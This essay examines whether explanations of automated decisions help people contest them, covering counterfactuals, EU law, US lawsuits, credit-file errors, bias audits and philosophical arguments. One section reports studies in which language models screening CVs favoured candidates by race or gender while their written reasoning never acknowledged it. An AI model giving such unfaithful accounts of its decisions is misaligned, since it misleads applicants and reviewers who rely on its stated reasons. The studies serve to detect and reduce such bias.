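The right explanation can help someone contest a discriminatory decision. In a hypothetical case, an applicant named Kenji learns that he would have got a job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white, but a system that reports the nearest counterfactual would mention only the experience, because the extra year is the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual about a fact the employer is not allowed to use, however large the change. People can't alter most of these facts, so a letter written for recourse, to show applicants what they could change, will tend to leave out what they need to contest the decision.

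Ruling out discrimination requires testing combinations of the facts the model must not use. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Three such facts with two values each have 7 combinations to test, and ten have 1,023.

A subtler problem is that an accurate model can fit a particular person poorly. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he would not be high-risk if he ate meat. The model is 95% accurate and has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him.

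Huang and Grote use this case to show how much medical knowledge he would need, and it makes the point even better than they intend. Thalassemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue, so a review might find that the prediction was right for a different reason. Showing that a model's reasoning doesn't fit someone is a good way to get a review, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the prediction was right.

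Counterfactuals are least suited to clerical errors. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. She will notice the error if the bank's letter happens to give a lower ratio that would have been enough and that she already meets, but not if it mentions her savings instead. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask applicants to confirm their records. This is also the best remedy for Maya. It requires no explanation of the model, and the bank could do it before making a decision.

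### Repeated questions and a case worker

Because no single counterfactual works for everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. Maya could ask what would happen if her debt ratio were 15%, then if she had lived at her address for six years. Letting her choose the questions would make it harder for the bank to send only the explanations that suit it.

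The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. If the bank replied with scores, reconstructing Maya's scorecard would take only four questions, one for the starting points and one for each of the three facts. The bank could protect the scorecard somewhat by answering only "accepted" or "refused".

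People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows about her own life but not which part of it is relevant. They suggest giving people a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who would play the doctor's role. A case worker might have suggested that Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, ask how the personality test affected the result.

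This is probably both the most useful and the most expensive idea in either paper. Huang and Grote admit that their proposal may conflict with business secrets and help well-off people game the system, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable. A cheaper version might start by checking the file and offer a case worker only to people who still have a specific doubt.

Both papers limit contestability to reversing individual decisions. They argue that ordinary counterfactuals are inadequate for this and that people should be able to query the model themselves. Yaojun's diagnosis is a clear example of what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

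Huang and Grote differ most from Freiesleben and colleagues over discrimination. If Kenji shows that his race changed the result, Huang and Grote would let him contest it even if the model's prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can object on ethical grounds, but leave those objections out of their account. A biased model can meet their standard of correctness if the world it learned from was biased too. They also assume that the decision-maker wants to follow its own principles, and leave adversarial cases for future work. Huang and Grote's description of the parties seems more realistic for a lender, although Freiesleben and colleagues are clearer about what the lender would have to concede.

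### What EU law gives people

Whether Maya can get any of this evidence depends on the law. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and, where a decision is automated, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, allowing them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

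Neither article uses the phrase "right to explanation". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would effectively create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They read Article 15 as covering only how a system works in general. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and it is part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

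The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of this. The case began when a lender refused someone credit after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, treated the weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be unable to get an explanation, because the bureau would say that it hadn't made the decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

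In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked for the logic behind the assessment, and Austrian authorities and courts found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. When she tried to have that finding enforced, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

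The court ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling people how much changes in their data would have affected the result could be enough.

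The company can't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected national rules that automatically deny access to trade secrets.

The court based this right largely on people's need to contest decisions, but the explanation it suggested resembles a counterfactual, which often gives people too little information to contest them. It could work well for Maya's wrong debt ratio. If the bank says that a ratio of 20% or less would have been enough, she will see the mistake at once, and another article of the regulation entitles her to have the entry corrected. She can raise her job contract under the right to give her point of view, although the bank does not have to agree with her.

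Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the regulation should also entitle people to learn how many equally good models would have decided differently. They base this on the right to an explanation and on Recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. Their argument seems doubtful after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because the right covers the procedure actually applied, and the bank never applied the other nine models to Maya.

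The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current version on the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but Maya's scorecard may be too simple to count as an AI system.

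Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right to an explanation. It is therefore most useful when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the decision might not count as solely automated. It doesn't give people a right to contest the decision, so someone who receives an explanation under it has to find that right in another law.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But amendments published in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system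 to explain. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in the Act's third annex, which already includes credit scoring. As written, the Act already gives Maya the right, but she would be safer relying on the GDPR until December 2027.

### When lawsuits opened up the method

Some of the clearest successes against automated decisions come from the United States, where people sued public bodies under constitutional or administrative law.

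In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could receive. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not say why. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed how the algorithm worked. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software company had used a version that failed to account for diabetes and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them.

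These mistakes were in the program, so Dobbs could not have found them by checking every entry in her own file. A faithful explanation of her 32 hours would have accurately described the faulty program. Lawyers and the algorithm's designer had to compare what the software did with what it was supposed to do. Even then, a state judge struck down the method in 2018 because the state had adopted it without proper public notice, not because of the mistakes.

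Idaho used a formula to cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and a federal court made the state hand over the formula, so experts could examine how the state had built it. Richard Eppink, the lawyer who led the case, has said that the state threw out about two-thirds of its records because of errors before fitting the formula to the rest. In 2016 the court ruled that the budget system violated the participants' right to due process, and a settlement covering about 4,000 people required the state to develop a new one.

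Teachers in Houston got less disclosure but still won something. Their school district used a system from the software company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its equations and code secret, and the teachers' expert testified that nobody could check a score without them. Correcting a score was also difficult because the system compared teachers with one another. One teacher's correction could change everyone else's score, and the district would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis.

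In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The judge thought SAS could keep its code secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

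No one in these cases overturned their result by using an explanation of it. In Arkansas and Idaho, lawyers and experts examined the whole method, and in Houston the winning argument was that people had no way to check their scores. That argument wouldn't help Maya against a private bank in the United States, because constitutional due process binds only the government. The people who sued also had lawyers willing to work for years on behalf of everyone affected, which most people with a wrong score don't have.

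### Errors people find in their credit files

Checking a file for mistakes is much easier than examining a method, and there is good evidence that it works. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on a study of 1,001 people who went through their credit reports from the three national bureaus. Out of every 100 participants, approximately:

- 26 found at least one error that could affect their credit score;
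- 21 got a bureau to change a report after they disputed it;
- 13 saw a score change as a result;
- 5 moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

Most people who complained therefore got something changed. One in 20 is also a large number when the bureaus hold files on some 200 million people. However, a researcher went through the reports with the participants and showed them how to file a dispute, much as Huang and Grote's case worker would. Without that help, people would probably find fewer errors and dispute fewer of those they found.

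They also didn't need an explanation of how their scores were calculated. They needed to see the data, recognise what was wrong and send a complaint to someone with a legal duty to investigate it. An explanation could still have saved time by showing which entries affected their scores, since about half of the people who found an error saw no change in their score.

The bureaus did not resolve every dispute. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had at least one unresolved complaint. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, and 84 still believed that their report contained an error. About half of the 84 planned to give up on their disputes.

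## Whether explanations reveal discrimination

People can often spot a wrong entry in their credit file because they know their own lives. Discrimination is harder to spot because it is a difference in how a decision-maker treats groups, and each person sees only their own result. So the hope that lenders will discriminate less if they have to give reasons depends on whether anyone can recognise discrimination in those reasons.

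### How a scorecard can discriminate

Suppose Maya is a recent immigrant. The crudest way for her bank to discriminate would be to take 50 points off the score of anyone born abroad. A faithful explanation of her score could include that rule. If the bank left it out of her letter, someone with access to the model could still find it by changing the birthplace in her file and rerunning the model.

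The bank's actual scorecard has no entry for birthplace, but it gives 10 points for each year at an address. If the immigrants who apply average two years at their address and everyone else averages eight, the immigrants score 60 points lower on average, all else equal, so years at an address acts as a proxy for immigrant status. Someone with Maya's income and debts who has lived at the same address for eight years scores 420 and gets the loan.

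The bank could also discriminate through the records used to train its model. Suppose its staff record a default after one missed payment if the borrower is an immigrant, but after three for anyone else. A model fitted to these records will learn that immigrants default more often, and facts that are common among immigrants will lower people's scores. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias, meaning that the model learns to predict a biased proxy for the outcome its designers care about.

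Explanations of single decisions do little to reveal discrimination when a factor such as time at address acts as a proxy for being an immigrant. A bank can truthfully tell every immigrant it refuses "too short a time at address", and send an identical letter to a refused local who moved recently. Someone who collected 100 letters to immigrants, all giving this reason, would still need to know how many immigrants the bank had accepted and what happened to everyone else who applied to tell whether its scoring put immigrants at a disadvantage.

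Changing the birthplace and running the model again doesn't reveal discrimination either, because the scorecard ignores birthplace and Maya would score 360 both times. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend using a causal model to work out what else would differ if Maya had been born elsewhere. If she had grown up in the country, she might have lived at her address for eight years, and then she would have had the loan. This test exposes time at address as a proxy for birthplace, but it requires knowing how immigration affects where people live and for how long. Kusner and Loftus point out that data alone generally can't establish that.

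A 60-point gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the bank could reply that people with long stays repay more often, whether or not they are immigrants. One way to check is to compare the repayment rates of immigrants and other borrowers with the same score. If 90% of the immigrants who score 410 repay and only 80% of the others do, the scorecard underrates immigrants. A letter explaining one person's score doesn't include these repayment rates.

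### A health score that predicted costs

The best-known case of a biased target is a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

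The score did not use race. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they built it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty poorer patients have in getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

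To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An explanation of a single score would almost certainly not have revealed this. A Black patient who fell just short of the cutoff might have learned that her score was low because she had few appointments and low medical bills the year before. The explanation would have been true, and her doctor might even have taken it as good news. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* similarly suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little treatment.

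Disclosing that the score predicted cost would have been a better clue to the bias, but the industry already knew this. Predicting cost was standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they did it. A careless auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would also have found almost nothing wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). The researchers found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

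The researchers' access to the data also let them test a fix. They trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Among the highest-scoring patients, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that no longer predicting cost alone reduced the bias by 84%.

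### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the re-arrest score, also depended on comparing many people. Its journalists obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk.

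Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the charge of bias, arguing that a rating should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race. By that standard, COMPAS did fairly well. Among the defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

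Both sides had their figures right. The following invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| New arrest | 50 | 20 |
| High risk, new arrest | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk defendants with a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| Share of defendants with no new arrest rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and in both the score catches 60% of the people who have a new arrest. But a person in group A who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to have had a high-risk rating. This follows from arithmetic:

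false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of the group with a new arrest, v is the share of high-risk defendants with a new arrest, and t is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had rated high risk. If v and t are the same in two groups but p is not, the false alarm rates must differ, unless there are no false alarms or no one with a new arrest was rated high risk. In Broward County, p was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar one for other measures. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) counts more than fifty proposed fairness measures, many of them incompatible.

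The conflict would not have come up if people had seen only explanations of individual scores. A defendant might have learned that COMPAS rated him high risk because he was young and had several earlier arrests. Nobody could have known that day whether the rating was a false alarm, and one false alarm would not have shown a racial disparity. ProPublica did not need the formula for its analysis. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe disclosed some of the factors behind the scores but kept its calculations secret.

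Neither side's figures address the objection that arrests are a poor measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the predictions that both sides counted as correct were right only about what the police would do. The same problem arises when a health score is checked against costs, but it is harder to solve here because no laboratory test can show whether someone committed a crime.

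### What reviewers look for

A bank could show explanations to a loan officer who reviews many refusals, instead of relying on applicants to spot discrimination. EU law and many company policies depend on human reviewers like this. The experimental evidence on whether explanations help them catch biased recommendations is not encouraging.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to work out someone's occupation from a short biography and an AI system's recommendation. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the recommendation. For some participants, these words revealed gender, and for others they seemed relevant to the job. According to Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the words revealed gender. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. When the words seemed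 relevant, participants tended to accept mistakes that matched gender stereotypes.

Participants were apparently judging whether the reasons looked respectable, which is a poor way to find a proxy. A loan officer who sees "time at address" has no reason to be suspicious, because it looks like something a lender should consider. The explanation might make her more confident in the decision to refuse Maya. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations of this type do not reliably make outcomes fairer.

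Earlier research on accuracy had similar results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, found that explanations often failed to help people judge when to rely on the advice, and in many studies made their judgment worse. It argues that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. For example, anyone can check the solution to a maze if the explanation traces the path. But a loan officer can't verify from Maya's file that the bank treats immigrants fairly, however clear the explanation is.

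Explanations can also show reviewers the system's results for whole groups. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. Participants made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice plus a display of how biased the AI was. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners was smallest with the display.

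This sounds promising until one looks at the number of cases. The researchers measured the size of the difference without regard to its direction, and anyone who judges only a few cases will show a large difference by luck. I calculated roughly what to expect from participants with no bias at all who are right 60% of the time:

| | Cases | Difference found | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
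| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Advice and bias display | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and decided that the unequal numbers would not matter. But luck could account for the whole improvement, so the experiment provides little evidence that the displays work. The displays also contained random figures, so participants could not have used them to tell good advice from bad.

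People can correct some bias without any special explanation. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, an AI system's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness where higher is fairer. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand.

The doctors who reviewed the health score corrected little of its racial bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The expected figure was 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if the doctors had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score. The doctors had extra information from each patient's records, but they saw patients one at a time, and the bias was in how the score compared patients.

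### When a language model screens applicants

A reviewer might expect a language model's explanations to reveal more, because the model can write out its reasoning in full. Karvonen and Marks had models decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender, and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but failed once the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, for example, one model's preference for Black candidates grew from 2% to 11%.

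All the biases the researchers found favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with another language model, and found none. They also looked closely at 63 CVs on which changing the race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no acknowledgement of either in its reasoning. A white man denied an interview because of this bias would have received a plausible explanation based on his experience and skills.

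Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because models can respond to other signs of race. In another test, the researchers took the names off the CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The follow-up by Arcuschin and colleagues used a wider search and found the same pattern in hiring. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points, without giving this as a reason. One race-related factor was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's loan assessments sometimes mentioned such a factor and described it as irrelevant, so a reader would still have to test whether that was true.

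These were ordinary models that nobody had asked to hide anything. People who control an explanation can also make it mislead on purpose.

### Explanations as a tool for experts

Explanations are more useful to engineers who can look inside a model and compare many cases. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) describes a model trained on deliberately gender-imbalanced data to predict people's occupations from their biographies. A feature attribution showed that "she" and "mrs." counted towards a prediction of nurse, and that "she" and "her" counted against a prediction of surgeon. An engineer can see from this that something is wrong before counting any results.

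Amazon's abandoned CV tool had a similar fault. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down graduates of women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A list of its most influential words might have exposed this quickly. But the same paper warns that explanations made afterwards are a particularly unreliable way to audit hiring tools. A harmless-looking word that mostly men use would also be easy to overlook.

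Explanations work best after someone has already found a difference between groups. Suppose an audit at Maya's bank finds that immigrants score 72 points lower on average. Because the scorecard simply adds up its facts, the bank can divide that difference exactly:

| Fact | Immigrants | Others | Weight | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000s) | 34 | 36 | +4 | 8 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 32 | 30 | −2 | 4 |
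| Years at address | 2 | 8 | +10 | 60 |
| Average score | 392 | 464 | | 72 |

The address rule accounts for 60 of the 72 points, so the bank can start by refitting the scorecard without it and measuring the loss in accuracy. This breakdown of the points uses the same arithmetic as a single applicant's feature attribution, but it compares two groups, and Maya can't do it from her letter.

Engineers can sometimes also reduce a model's bias by changing its internal activity. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial examples to find patterns in four open models' internal activity that tracked race and gender, then held those patterns at a neutral value. The differences in interview rates fell to less than 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The method also worked on the college test. It lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. However,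 comparing pairs of matched CVs had revealed the bias in the first place, and the models' stated reasons had not.

### What outcome audits need and miss

An outcome audit needs data that outsiders rarely have. ProPublica could get the scores of 18,610 people only because Florida has strong public records laws. It matched them by name and date of birth to around 80,000 criminal records it had downloaded. A sample it checked had an error rate of nearly 4%. It also needed each defendant's race, which the sheriff's office had recorded. Maya's bank has no duty to give journalists its files and may not know which applicants are immigrants. Obermeyer would prefer developers to do basic audits before a product reaches patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

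Audits also need data on many applicants. If a bank's true acceptance rates are 50% for immigrants and 60% for other applicants, an auditor needs nearly 400 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. A small lender may never have that many, and the problem is worse for smaller groups, such as immigrant women over 60.

Even a large audit can give false reassurance if it measures the wrong thing. Kusner and Loftus describe a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under which a group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A bank that accepts 50% of immigrants and 60% of others would meet that standard, with a ratio of 83%, even if the immigrants were the better borrowers. The hiring audits New York City requires compare only selection rates, so they can't detect such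 unfairness either.

Comparing predictions with what people later do is more informative, but a lender learns only whether the people it accepted repaid, not whether the people it refused would have. If the address rule mostly keeps out immigrants who would have repaid, the bank's records will not show these mistakes. The bank could find out by accepting a random sample of applicants below the cut-off, but it would lose money on some of them.

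Tests that change one fact and compare decisions avoid this difficulty because they don't require repayment records, and they also work on a single person's file. But Kusner and Loftus caution that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so these tests can underestimate discrimination. They can also miss a bias. When Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by planting 40 hidden biases in a model, it found 34 of them.

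Average acceptance rates also don't show how individuals were treated. A bank whose staff favour immigrants in one branch and turn them away in another could still accept immigrants and others at equal rates overall. Even if an audit finds that the bank refuses too many immigrants, Maya won't know whether she is one of those it should have accepted. To find out, the bank would have to correct the scorecard and score her again.

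## Whether people have a right to an explanation

If audits find discrimination better than explanations do, Maya's bank might propose paying for audits instead of explaining its refusals. If she has a right to an explanation, though, the bank owes her one even if explanations rarely change anything and the money could do more good elsewhere. EU law gives people this right in some cases. Philosophers disagree about whether people would have it without any law, partly because they have different kinds of explanation in mind.

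### Knowing that a fact counted and knowing why it should

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a lender that turns down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Once told this, the applicant knows what made the difference, but she may reasonably ask why loan history should matter. A long history may show that someone handles credit responsibly, or it may only correlate with wealth, in which case the lender is favouring people who already have money. The causal explanation is the same in both cases, but the rule is much easier to justify if it picks out responsible borrowers.

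A justification can be good even if it played no part in producing the decision, and a real motive can be a poor justification. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood to get tested for a contagious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk. Babic and colleagues also point to US appeals judges, who generally check whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't investigate what really moved the judge.

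Maya's bank can find out which facts led to her refusal by changing her file and rerunning the model, but that doesn't justify its rule about years at an address. Showing that years at an address predict repayment may not be enough either, because having rich parents probably predicts repayment too, and many people would object to a lender that awarded points for that.

### The interest in speaking for oneself

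Most of the recent debate responds to an argument by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may choose to do. Such a limit needs a strong defence, because it burdens them and can burden others too. For explanations, the defence has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within institutions they cannot avoid.
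2. Opaque rules and decisions threaten this interest.
3. Protecting it takes explanations, because evidence that something went wrong is not enough.
4. Decision-makers can give these explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to stand up for oneself with knowledge of the rules. It includes having some say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. These abilities support each other. For example, spending years qualifying for a job makes little sense if you could lose the job because of an error that nobody would fix.

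The interest is weighty only in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid. An institution is hierarchical if some people in it make rules for others, and hard to avoid if it can coerce people or distributes things they can hardly do without. Courts and welfare agencies clearly qualify. Lending is less clear, because Maya can apply to another bank. Vredenburgh accepts that explaining any one set of criteria matters less where lenders use a variety of scoring models. But if most banks buy their scores from the same few bureaus, applying elsewhere won't help Maya much.

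One objection is that people need to speak up for themselves only because institutions make mistakes, so a reliable enough system would remove most of that need. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) reviews several such arguments. Alex London, for example, argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments without knowing why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one would leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman connects this view with John Rawls's idea that a procedure can be just if it leads to the right result often enough, as a criminal trial should.

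But the trial example also counts against the objection, because most people think a defendant should get to speak even when the evidence is overwhelming and what she says is unlikely to change the verdict. And if a perfectly accurate model refuses Maya because she would default, she still doesn't know how to become someone who wouldn't. So the objection weakens the case for explanations as a way to correct mistakes, but it barely affects Maya's interest in planning.

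### Opaque machines and opaque officials

Vredenburgh illustrates the threat with IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find no one to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

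John Zerilli and colleagues object that critics hold machines to a standard that no official meets. People don't expect a loan officer to explain a refusal by describing what happened in her brain. They usually settle for a few reasons, some of which may be rationalisations, and Zerilli and colleagues think they should accept the same from a machine. Babic and colleagues similarly compare the human mind to a black box. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar uses of social and natural science in policy, and that nothing warrants the difference.

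Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that machines should sometimes have to be more transparent than people. One reason to agree is that machines make mistakes no person would. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. People can usually guess where another person's judgement will fail, because they share most of it. They can't do this with a model, so they need more information before relying on one. A model's mistakes also affect everyone it scores, not only the customers of one eccentric loan officer.

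Another argument is that giving reasons changes how people behave. An officer who has told Maya that a debt ratio above 20% is too high will find it awkward to approve the next applicant at 35%, and may start to follow the rule just because she has stated it. When software generates an explanation after a model has scored an applicant, the explanation does not change how the model scores the next one.

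Vredenburgh's argument avoids much of this dispute because it applies to any opaque institution, with or without computers. The paper opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court condemns Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh holds that the requirements for explaining decisions should be at least as strict for algorithms as for people, because computer scientists can produce explanations easily. This reason is weaker than it looks, because many of the easily produced explanations are unfaithful.

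Whether it's fair to require more explanation for automated decisions than for human ones seems to depend on the kind of explanation people want. It's hard to see why a bank should have to justify its model's rules more fully than the rules it gives its staff. But people can reasonably ask for a fuller account of what caused a model's decision, because the bank can rerun the model with one fact changed and can't do that with a loan officer.

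### Whether evidence would be enough

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs that he was qualified to do. All the applications included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, but had received no negative feedback about his behaviour at work since then. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies were discriminating.

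Behm never got an explanation, but one piece of evidence from a friend was enough for a complaint. So one could argue that people need only evidence of unfairness, such as audit results, which costs decision-makers less than explanations do. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and probably wouldn't have seen that "red" pointed to discrimination.

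That is surely true, but it may show that people need lawyers more than explanations. Vredenburgh's other example is better. Some employers treat applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, although it is doubtful that they are a good one. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score knows the cause of the decision, but she also needs to know the reason for the employer's rule. Unless she learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, she can't challenge that assumption.

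Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes necessary, for example when nothing else would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified. They argue that these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. In most other cases, they think an explanation is superfluous, impossible to get, or not the best way to give people what they want from it.

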